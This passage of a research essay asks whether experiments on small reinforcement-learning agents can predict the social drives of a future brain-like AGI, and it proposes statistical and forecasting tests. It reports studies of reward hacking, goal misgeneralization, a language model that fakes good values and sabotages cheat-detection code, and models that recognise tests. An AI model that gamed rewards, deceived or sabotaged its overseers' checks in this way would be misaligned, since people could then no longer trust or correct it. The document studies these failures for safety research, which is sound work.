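Lee and colleagues then changed the size of the networks. The part that processed images for choosing actions had 2, 4 or 15 layers, and so did the part that processed them for making predictions. The birds grouped at every network size and at all three camera resolutions. They failed to group in only one version, where the curiosity bonus was a tenth of its usual strength. The penalty for moving had not changed, so the weaker bonus may not have outweighed it.

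In this experiment the reward mattered more than the size of the network, which gives some support to the view that the results would carry over to larger networks. But the range tested, from 2 to 15 layers, is narrow, and the result may not hold far beyond it because the bonus depends on the bird's own prediction errors. A learner good enough to predict its neighbours would get no bonus for following them, and might leave to look for something more surprising.

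Longer training could have the same effect. Lee and colleagues turned learning off before testing the birds, and warn that birds that kept learning would go on seeking unpredictable experiences. They defend this choice by noting that many young animals form attachments during a short sensitive period. A brain-like AGI would have no such period unless its programmers built one in. If curiosity were its only reason to spend time with people, it might lose interest once it understood them.

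### When the harder behaviour wins

In other experiments, larger networks did change how agents treated each other, and the direction of the change depended on the game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of selfish agents with deep Q-learning. In the game Gathering, agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. Firing brings no reward itself, but two hits remove the other agent for a while, leaving all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

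The standard networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes and varied two other settings. The table shows how each change affected selfish behaviour in each game.

| Change to the agents | Firing at the other agent (Gathering) | Hunting alone (Wolfpack) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |

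Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that, in both games, the larger network learned more of the behaviour that is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, which hardly depends on what the other agent does. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes coordination, while a wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner.

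If this explanation is right, researchers could use it to judge which findings would survive. They could list the complicated ways of satisfying a drive that a small agent can't learn, and expect a larger agent to discover some of them. The food-sharing task has none, because the agent can only eat the food or pass it. An agent with a larger network should therefore share about as much as one with a small network, and we would learn little from that about an AGI with thousands of ways to keep someone fed.

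Leibo and colleagues' results in Gathering are hard to extrapolate to a more capable agent, which would probably have a larger network, look further ahead and remember more. Having a larger network or looking further ahead made agents more aggressive, but remembering more made them less so. They tested each change separately, so we can't tell from their results what would happen if all three came together. Aggression also depended on the environment. When apples grew back very quickly, even far-sighted agents did not learn to shoot, because they had nothing to gain from it.

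### Sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that behaviour can change suddenly as agents get larger, so researchers may get no warning. They built nine proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designer wants, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true goal. Within each simulation, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

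With five of the nine proxies, larger agents did worse by the true goal. In four of those five cases, the decline was sudden.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but they rewarded the agent for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose that there are twenty cars, and that all of them would travel at 28 metres per second if one of them merged. If that car stops instead, the other nineteen can travel at 30, and the average rises:

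$$\frac{19 \times 30 + 0}{20} = 28.5$$

The passengers in the stopped car never arrive. Pan and colleagues used a network with only four hidden units as their example of acceptable driving, so tests on small agents would have made this reward look safe.

More capable agents did not always do harm. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and restrictions low on average. This counted as a failure only because the true goal included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat.

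Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew were flawed, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The existence of the thresholds matters more. Yoshida and Man's reward is also a proxy, since it counts a partner's energy rather than the partner's overall welfare. Small agents that treat their partners well could all be on the safe side of a threshold.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a small agent could help people spot a harmful larger one. They compared each new agent's actions with those of a trusted small or medium-sized agent and flagged large differences. They tried three measures of difference on five tasks. A good measure should score a harmful agent higher than an acceptable one, and guessing would do this half the time. Each measure did it less than 60 per cent of the time on at least one task. A large difference can simply mean that the larger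 agent is better at the task.

Behaviour can also change suddenly as networks get deeper when the goal is right. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach targets, using networks with between 4 and 1,024 layers. A humanoid robot with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 layers it walked. When a wall stood in the way, a robot with a 64-layer network collapsed on the ground, while one with 256 layers vaulted over the wall or sat on top and wriggled across. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, which differed between tasks.

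The robot had the same goal at every network depth, but how it reached that goal varied with depth. With a social drive, we care about the method as much as the goal. A person who wants company can make friends or take hostages, and we couldn't tell which a learner preferred if it were too weak to do either.

These jumps depended on the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues found them with contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to tell which future states its actions lead to. Networks trained with standard algorithms that learn from errors in predicted reward gained nothing from more than 4 layers. A researcher who had tried only those algorithms might have concluded that depth didn't matter. Nobody knows what algorithm a brain-like AGI would use, or therefore where its thresholds would be.

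To find the cause of the improvement, Wang and colleagues also trained a deep network and a shallow one on the same experience, which a third network, the collector, had gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, because a shallow collector had not explored enough of the world. A more capable agent therefore gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches, even in the same simulated world.

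### Smooth scores and changing behaviour

Some properties of reinforcement learning change smoothly with size. Researchers describe them with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to small training runs and used to predict larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that AlphaZero's strength at two board games followed a power law in network size and in training compute. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) used small runs to work out the best settings for large ones and how to divide a budget between data and computation.

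Raw scores are often less regular. In the space game StarPilot, an agent earns a point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by measuring an agent in terms of computation. An agent's "intrinsic performance" $I$ is the least computation that would be enough to train an agent with the same score. They found that

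$$\frac{1}{I^{b}} = \frac{k_1}{N^{u}} + \frac{k_2}{E^{v}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants that differ between games. If either the network or the amount of experience is too small, increasing the other hardly helps. The law fits well, but part of its smoothness comes from the choice of measure, because intrinsic performance is defined so that the best agents at each level of computation lie on a straight line. Two agents with the same intrinsic performance could also play quite differently.

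Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made the most impressive forecast. They borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, the best rating for a given amount of computation $C$ was about

$$\text{Elo} = 224 \log_{10} C - 1987$$

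An agent trained with ten times as much computation as another would therefore beat it on about 78 per cent of levels. Zheng and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations and used it to predict the result of a run of $10^{19}$. The prediction was about 81 points too high, which is an error of 11 percentage points in the chance of winning.

But the agents' behaviour in Craftax had changed abruptly at a smaller scale. With up to $10^{14}$ operations, agents improved mainly by getting better at defeating enemies. With three times as many, they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward, and largely stopped fighting on the way. For a while, smaller networks did better than larger ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that extra size didn't help because the agents could reuse the capacity they had devoted to fighting, while a smaller network could train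 on more gameplay with the same amount of computation.

This is weaker evidence against scaling laws than it may seem, because the switch happened below the range that Zheng and colleagues used to fit their law for ratings. But it does show that a trend in behaviour can reverse while agents keep improving. Someone who had studied only the smallest agents would have wrongly predicted that larger ones would fight more aggressively.

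In a cleaner example, Pan and colleagues gave a traffic agent finer control over its acceleration. Its training reward stayed about the same while its performance on the true goal got worse, so anyone watching only the training reward would have missed the decline.

A reward can stay the same while behaviour changes because it is a single number, and different behaviours can add up to the same total. Take an agent with Yoshida and Man's coupling, which counts its partner's relief at half the value of its own. It could earn 100 points by relieving 100 units of its own need. It could also earn 100 by relieving 60 units of its own need and 80 of its partner's:

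$$100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 60 + 0.5 \times 80 = 100$$

A scaling law that correctly predicted the 100 points would not predict whether the partner ate. Researchers could more usefully fit a law to the amount of sharing, but the thresholds Pan and colleagues found suggest that such a curve might look smooth until it changes abruptly.

Scaling laws for language models have the same limitation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning continues. The test problems are new to the model but of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Even the scores are hard to predict far ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation used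 to fit them, and that forecasts in coding and planning varied more. A brain-like AGI would surely need more than twice the computation that a food-sharing agent uses, though nobody knows how much more.

### More training or more varied training

Training an agent for longer does not correct a wrong goal if pursuing that goal never reduces its reward. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran straight past it to the end of the level. They were still good at dodging enemies, which shows that they had learned to go right and were not simply confused.

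*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, and it still showed goal misgeneralization. A short calculation explains why so much training did not help. Suppose that the coin is somewhere else in a share $p$ of the training levels, and that an agent that always runs right hits it by accident in a share $q$ of those. The average cost of the wrong goal is then

$$10\,p\,(1-q)$$

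If $p$ is zero, the agent loses no reward by ignoring the coin, so no amount of training gives it a reason to prefer the coin. If $p$ is 2 per cent, it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of their training levels had it in a random place.

In another version of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But a little variety was not enough when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner, and they kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. We can't tell from one game how much variety another will need, let alone how many kinds of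 people an AGI would have to meet before it learned to care about all of them.

Changing what the training rewards can help as well. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so a situation that comes up once in a thousand levels hardly counts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead tries to minimise the agent's worst shortfall on any level:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\ell}\,\left[V^{*}(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\right]$$

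Here $V^{*}(\ell)$ is the best possible score on level $\ell$, and $V^{\pi}(\ell)$ is the agent's score. Missing the coin on one level in a thousand lowers the average score by 0.01 points, but lowers the score on that level by 10. In theory, an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. Current versions reduce it but sometimes fail. The method also works only if the revealing level is in the set, so it can't help with situations the designers never thought to include.

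One result of the CoinRun experiment is especially relevant to a brain-like AGI. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic in their PPO agents gave the highest value to standing next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made a wall that the agent could pass through, the actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate fell.

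So the agent's actor and critic had learned two different wrong goals. The actor's goal controlled the agent's behaviour, but the critic's goal would matter more in Byrnes's AGI, which would choose plans by their learned value. A planner with this critic would probably have stopped at the wall. To predict what a planner would do, researchers should therefore look at what a small agent's critic values as well as what the agent does.

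Longer training often means training on a series of different tasks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained PPO agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second object. They tested each agent with hundreds of pairs of objects and recorded which one it went to first. Agents still preferred features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents developed a weaker preference for the new feature than they otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the two goals could change which objects an agent preferred.

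An AGI that learned for years would go through many such stages. A goal it picked up early might still influence it long after its situation had changed and make new goals harder to form. The food-sharing agents go through only one stage of training, so they can't show whether this happens.

Brown and Young's results also offer some hope of predicting behaviour in new situations. The agents' choices were mostly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. A simple model with a few variables also predicted the preferences that a given series of training stages would produce.

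But such predictions may depend on small details of the set-up. Brown and Young's agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues, who also used PPO in mazes, found the opposite. When their agent, trained to find a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

### Language models as the largest test

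Language models are the largest systems trained with reinforcement learning, so they are the best available evidence about what happens far beyond the scale of the food-sharing agents. But they differ from a brain-like AGI in important ways. They start out by imitating human text, and their rewards usually depend on things like solving a problem or pleasing a judge, not on anything like hunger or sympathy. Most of them also stop learning before people use them.

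Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether reward hacking leads to other bad behaviour. The researchers gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to have good values and cooperating with malicious users. When asked to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

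Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread. This method is called inoculation prompting, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists several other studies of it.

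The model earned the same kind of reward for the same kind of cheating in both cases, but it behaved very differently in other situations. A plausible explanation is that it had learned from human text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the new instructions broke that association. A small agent has no such associations. Metoyer's agents, for example, could learn to press a reset button for easy reward, but they had no concept of cheating that would link this to sabotage. A brain-like AGI might well have that concept, especially if it read what people write. Whether the concept would affect its behaviour in the same way is unknown, because it would not have started out by imitating people.

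Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this but not conclusive. OpenAI's agents cheated on tasks and hacked other companies, but the hacking may have been another attempt to succeed at their tasks rather than a result of learning to cheat. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that different kinds of harmful training data left different internal patterns in the same model. Bad behaviour may therefore spread differently in each case, which would make its spread harder to predict from any single experiment.

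Other work on language models is more encouraging about small experiments. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Alaa Khaddaj, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry trained models of different sizes on different datasets and compared their predictions. Changes in training data generally had strongly correlated effects on small and large models. A developer can therefore often find out which data would be better for a large model by testing the options on a small one.

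This is good evidence for claims about order, such as which data improves a model more at a given task, but weaker evidence for claims about how large the effects are. A strong overall correlation can also hide a few cases where large and small models react in opposite ways, and those may be the ones that matter for safety. The models also all learned to predict text by the same method, so the study doesn't show whether a reward would have similar effects on a small PPO agent and a brain-like AGI.

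Recent language models often identify their situation as a possible test, which small agents cannot do. This makes a large model's good behaviour harder to interpret, for the same reason that Byrnes expects correction to fail with capable planners.

### From a small agent to a language model

Researchers have taken at least one idea about social behaviour, called self-other overlap, from a small reinforcement learner to large language models. The idea is that an agent will deceive others less if its network represents them in much the same way as it represents itself. Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

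Carauleanu and colleagues began with a simple simulated world. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a rival that didn't know tried to find it. The first agent could mislead its rival by heading for the wrong landmark. The researchers trained the first agent's network to respond to situations involving the rival more like it responded to situations involving the agent itself. After this training, the agent deceived its rival less.

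They applied the same idea to three language models, using pairs of similar sentences, one about the model and one about someone else. In the main test, a would-be burglar asked the model which room to go to, and an answer counted as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the room without the valuable object.

| Language model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
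| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 2.7% |

The method transferred impressively across systems with different architectures and hugely different sizes, and the effect did not weaken in the larger language models. But the test is narrow, and many people would say that a good person should lie to a burglar. The models may also have learned something shallower than honesty. If a model answers a question about the burglar's best choice as if it were about its own, it will name the room with the valuable object. This requires no concern for the burglar or the truth.

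Self-other overlap also works differently from an innate drive. Carauleanu and colleagues changed the networks' internal activity directly, while Yoshida and Man changed the reward and let the agent learn what to do. To use the first method, researchers have to find pairs of matching situations, one involving the agent and one involving someone else, which they can do in a small world or a short text. In a brain-like AGI, they would have to find the matching thoughts among concepts the AGI had learned for itself, so they would face the symbol grounding problem again.

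## What experiments could settle the question

Nobody can observe a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers can test whether a drive's effects in some learners predict its effects in others they have not yet trained. If such predictions fail even among today's algorithms, we have little reason to trust them for an algorithm nobody has written.

### How many runs a claim needs

Chance plays a large part in training. An agent starts from random weights and explores partly at random, so researchers repeat each experiment with different seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices.

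Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to teach a simulated robot to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the results into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If one group had also been given a different drive, the researchers might have attributed the difference to the drive.

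Results also depend on how an algorithm is coded. With the same size of network, three published implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on this task. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15 per cent. When Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of one of its algorithms, two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. A finding from one implementation of PPO therefore can't be assumed to hold for PPO agents in general until somebody repeats it with another.

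A standard formula gives the number of runs that a comparison of two drives needs:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that results vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when training language models. With that much variation, researchers need 16 runs per drive to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 99 runs per drive for a difference of 2 points.

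Some of the comparisons between drives used far too few runs. On "unlock and pick up", Metoyer's evolved reward beat the random-search reward by 0.055, but the results for each varied widely. If the true difference is that small, he needed about 140 runs of each reward to detect it reliably, and he had 20. A handful of runs would have been enough to detect the much larger gap between the hand-designed and evolved rewards in the locked corridor.

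Using only a few runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. *CRAX* (2026) trained agents on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On two of the tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that the median score, a common summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, while most published comparisons on these games used three or five. They recommend averaging the middle half of the scores, which takes fewer runs.

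Ignoring the worst runs is good practice for comparing game scores but risky for testing drives. If a drive leads to disaster in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will all look fine. Researchers would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster.

### Four hundred runs

Once researchers know how noisy their results are, they can vary the drive, the algorithm and the network size together. For example, they could compare the two drives described earlier, which reward an agent either when its partner's need falls (the "need" drive) or when its partner looks less hungry (the "appearance" drive). Suppose that, in a richer version of the food-sharing task, making a hungry partner look content takes a complicated trick.

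The researchers could use PPO, DQN, standard Dreamer and a modified Dreamer that applies the reward formula to the outcomes it predicts. Only the two Dreamers have world models. With five network sizes and ten seeds, the experiment takes

$$2 \times 4 \times 5 \times 10 = 400 \text{ runs}$$

Experimenters would have to retune each algorithm at each size. When Henderson and colleagues gave one version of PPO a larger network and left its other settings alone, its score on the running task fell from 2,201 to −1,180. Without retuning, experimenters could mistake a failure like that for an effect of size on the drive. Zheng and colleagues used small runs to predict good settings for ten times as much computation, which takes less computation than searching for the best settings every time. In Craftax, the resulting agents scored 63.5, compared with 64.8 for the best settings they found.

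The numbers in the next table are invented. Each is the percentage of time the partner is well fed under the need drive minus the percentage under the appearance drive. A negative number means the appearance drive did better.

| Algorithm | 16 units | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units | 4,096 units | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | +8 | −2 |
| DQN | −6 | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 | −2 |
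| Dreamer | −4 | 0 | +6 | +18 | +30 | +10 |
| Modified Dreamer | −4 | +2 | +10 | +22 | +40 | +14 |
| Average | −5 | −2 | +2 | +9.5 | +20.5 | +5 |

In this made-up case, small agents feed their partners slightly more under the appearance drive, perhaps because a partner's face changes sooner than its energy does. Larger agents learn to satisfy the drive while letting their partners go hungry.

Each difference $d_{as}$, for algorithm $a$ and size $s$, is the sum of four parts:

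$$d_{as} = m + u_a + v_s + w_{as}$$

The overall effect of changing the drive is $m$, which is 5 points here. The algorithm changes that effect by $u_a$, and the size changes it by $v_s$. The remainder, $w_{as}$, comes from the combination of algorithm and size, or from chance. For the largest modified Dreamer, $u_a$ is $14 - 5 = 9$ and $v_s$ is $20.5 - 5 = 15.5$. Adding these to $m$ gives 29.5. The effect in the table is 40, so $w_{as}$ is 10.5.

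If results vary between seeds by 5 points, as in *What Broke & Why*, the margin of error is about 4.4 points for each entry and 1 point for the overall average. The researchers could therefore report very confidently that the need drive is better by 5 points on average, even though it does worse in nine of the 20 combinations.

The order of the drives reverses as the networks grow. The appearance drive leads by 5 points at the smallest size and the need drive by 20.5 at the largest, each with a margin of error of about 2. The order also depends on the algorithm. At 256 units, the appearance drive leads by an average of 4 points in PPO and DQN, and the need drive leads by an average of 8 in the two Dreamers, each with a margin of error of about 3. The change from 18 to 30 points in standard Dreamer is less serious, because the need drive leads in both cases.

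With 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level, chance alone will produce about one false alarm. The researchers should therefore decide in advance what counts as a reversal.

Researchers could also hide one algorithm's results and try to predict them from the others. At 256 units, the difference between the drives averages −0.7 points across PPO, DQN and standard Dreamer, which suggests that the drives are about equally good. But under the modified Dreamer, the need drive is better by 10 points. This check is the closest to predicting a brain-like AGI, whose algorithm is also missing from the table.

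### Forecasts before the large runs

A reversal is easy to explain after it appears, so a harder test is to train only the three smallest sizes, publish forecasts for the larger ones, and then train those.

Metoyer did something similar when he put his tests and predictions in a public, time-stamped repository before running the search. His prediction that agents would fail once they could reset their needs came true, but one of his measures was nearly useless. It counted pressing the reset more than once per episode as evidence of wireheading, but an agent acting at random would also do that. By the end of training, his agents pressed it on 8 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected by chance. Trying each measure on a random agent first would catch this kind of mistake.

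Forecasts also need to be compared with simple baselines. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the course of training runs, compares them with rules such as repeating the last value. In the invented table, assuming that the largest networks would behave like the 256-unit ones gives an average error of 18.5 points. Extending a straight line through the three smallest sizes reduces the error to 11.7. Both methods get the order of the drives wrong for PPO and DQN. A researcher who reasoned that any large enough network would learn to fake contentment would get the order right for all four algorithms.

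Different forecasts can fit the same small runs, so a good fit isn't enough to choose between them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a steadily rising curve and one that levels off both fit the early training of language models. As training continued, a model trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while one also trained on coding levelled off.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a rule for predicting when a language model will develop the ability to copy repeated patterns. The researchers fixed the rule and then tested it once on ten new training runs of a wider model. All ten results fell within the predicted ranges. That is impressive, though a rule that was right only three quarters of the time would still get ten out of ten about 6 per cent of the time. They also measured how often the rule raised a false alarm by training models that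 could not develop the ability. Researchers who study drives could run the same check in worlds where no trick is possible.

Zheng and colleagues' forecasts were wrong by about 6 percentage points in the chance of winning at ten times the computation used in fitting, and by roughly twice that at a hundred times. Forecasts of the agents' average score were much less accurate than forecasts of their ratings. Anyone forecasting a drive's effects would similarly have to find a measure of helping that changes predictably, and a rating that only compares how much two agents help would not show whether either helps enough.

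The choice of test situation also matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program tried to infer an agent's reward by watching it in mazes. When the program chose the most informative mazes, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it did from 100 in mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. A useful test for the two drives above would involve a partner that nobody can feed, because only an agent with the appearance drive would still have a reason to make the partner look content.

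### Animals as a second target

Animal experiments could test whether a drive works similarly in artificial agents and in a real brain, which no programmer designed. Researchers would write a formula for a drive that an animal is known to have, adjust it on artificial agents, and then predict what the animal will do in a new situation.

Recent studies have done part of this. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, tested 20 different drives, such as kinds of curiosity, in a simulated fruit fly with no other reward. They trained it with a version of PPO, kept the body, network and training environment the same, and compared the results with recordings of real flies walking on a ball in the dark. The best match came from a drive to develop several behaviours that are easy to tell apart by what the fly senses. This drive reproduced much of the variety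 in how individual flies turn, as well as a brain signal that predicts turns about 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Some other drives matched the flies' average turning but not this signal, so researchers who looked only at average behaviour could have picked the wrong drive.

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, studied what happens when swimming stops having any effect. Real zebrafish give up for a while and then try again. The researchers compared five drives, and only their own made a simulated fish keep switching this way. But they had designed its reward to encourage switching, so this is weak evidence that they had found the fish's real drive.

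Both studies explained existing recordings. Both also used only PPO, so they can't show whether the same drives would match the animals under another algorithm. *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* comes closer to a forecast because it found two strategies among artificial agents in a risky balloon-inflating game, then found similar strategies in people. But it studied strategies for one task, not innate drives.

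Salt appetite would be a good subject for a real forecast, because *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* already models it with reinforcement learning. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt water arrived just as the lever withdrew. Researchers could add a 30-second delay between the two and train artificial agents on the same task. A planning agent that had learned what the lever led to should approach it as soon as the agent needed salt. If Byrnes is right that a rat's predictions about its body fade within seconds, real rats should not approach the lever. A sugar lever with the same delay would show whether the delay itself makes rats ignore levers.

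An experiment could also use food and water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, 11 mice that were both hungry and thirsty learned that one tone meant food and another meant water. The researchers then tested them when they were only hungry or only thirsty. Researchers could train artificial agents the same way and use them to predict something new, such as how a thirsty mouse responds to both tones at once.

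A successful forecast would show that a formula for a simple drive can carry over from a program to a small brain. Concern for others would be much harder to test, because nobody knows the formula for it in any animal. Researchers would also still have to extrapolate from an animal to an AGI, and would face the extrapolator's circle again.

### When algorithms agree

Suppose the need drive had come out ahead in all 20 combinations. How much would that tell us about an AGI?

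Climate scientists have a similar problem, because their models often agree about a future nobody can observe yet. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) concluded that agreement among current models does not by itself show that a prediction is likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. Models can share mistakes. PPO, DQN and Dreamer all train their networks by backpropagation, which the brain may not use, so simulations with all three could mispredict how a brain-like AGI would behave for the same reason.

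A formula that Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, uses to reply to Parker makes the problem clearer. Let $H$ mean that the need drive would also do better in the AGI, and let $E$ be the results $e_1, \dots, e_n$ from the different algorithms:

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{S(E, H)}{S(E, \text{not } H)} \times \prod_{i} \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \text{not } H)}$$

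$S$ measures how much more likely the results are to occur together than they would be if they were independent. Suppose each algorithm has an 80 per cent chance of favouring the need drive if $H$ is true and a 40 per cent chance if $H$ is false. Each result in favour of the need drive then doubles the odds of $H$. Four such results, if independent, would multiply the odds by 16 and turn even odds into a probability of 94 per cent. If the algorithms are so alike that they always give the same result, all four results only double the odds, which gives 67 per cent.

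Dethier thinks that agreement among models can still help answer a yes-or-no question if each model does better than a coin flip and the models are not too similar. He considers it implausible that climate models do worse than a coin flip, partly because scientists check them against the present climate. But nobody can check a small agent against an AGI, and it could well do worse than a coin flip on some questions. In the invented table, for example, the smallest agents all favour the appearance drive because they are too weak to exploit it.

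Agreement between algorithms is better evidence about which drive leads to more helping than about how much helping there will be. If every algorithm keeps the partner well fed between 70 and 80 per cent of the time, all the results also fall between 60 and 90 per cent, and agreement alone doesn't show which range to use.

Researchers could make the algorithms more varied by adding some that don't use backpropagation, such as evolution strategies or prospective configuration, but they would still be sampling from algorithms that people have already invented. If four out of four cases agree, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of $(4+1)/(4+2)$, or 83 per cent, that the next one will too. This assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the others, and we don't know that an AGI's algorithm would. Animals are valuable test cases because their brains are the closest existing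 thing to a brain-like AGI's algorithm.

### What would change people's minds

People who think the results carry over should become less confident if the order of two drives reverses between PPO and a world-model agent and the reversal persists after careful retuning. Cannell could reply that he always meant to retest designs at each level, but his plan also needs scaling theories that predict the next level. Repeated failures to predict results for a hidden algorithm or a larger network would therefore count against it. Repeated successes would be its best support so far.

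Byrnes should hardly change his mind if all 400 runs agree, because none of those agents can plan around its programmers or think of an option that the simulated world lacks. A successful forecast of animal behavior should matter more to him, because his argument is about the brain's unknown learning algorithm. If one formula predicted how both rats and artificial agents first react to a new situation, he would have less reason to worry about that algorithm, though he could still worry about an AGI's greater power and wider options.

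If forecasts from simulations kept coming true, it would be harder to defend the middle view that simulations show mechanisms but don't give forecasts. Someone guessing which of two drives will do better has a one in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. A record like that, across new algorithms as well as larger networks, would justify treating simulations as forecasts for similar learners. But the middle view would also be less convincing if researchers who understood the mechanism predicted no better than a straight-line extrapolation, because knowing how a drive worked in one agent would not have helped them predict the next agent's behavior.
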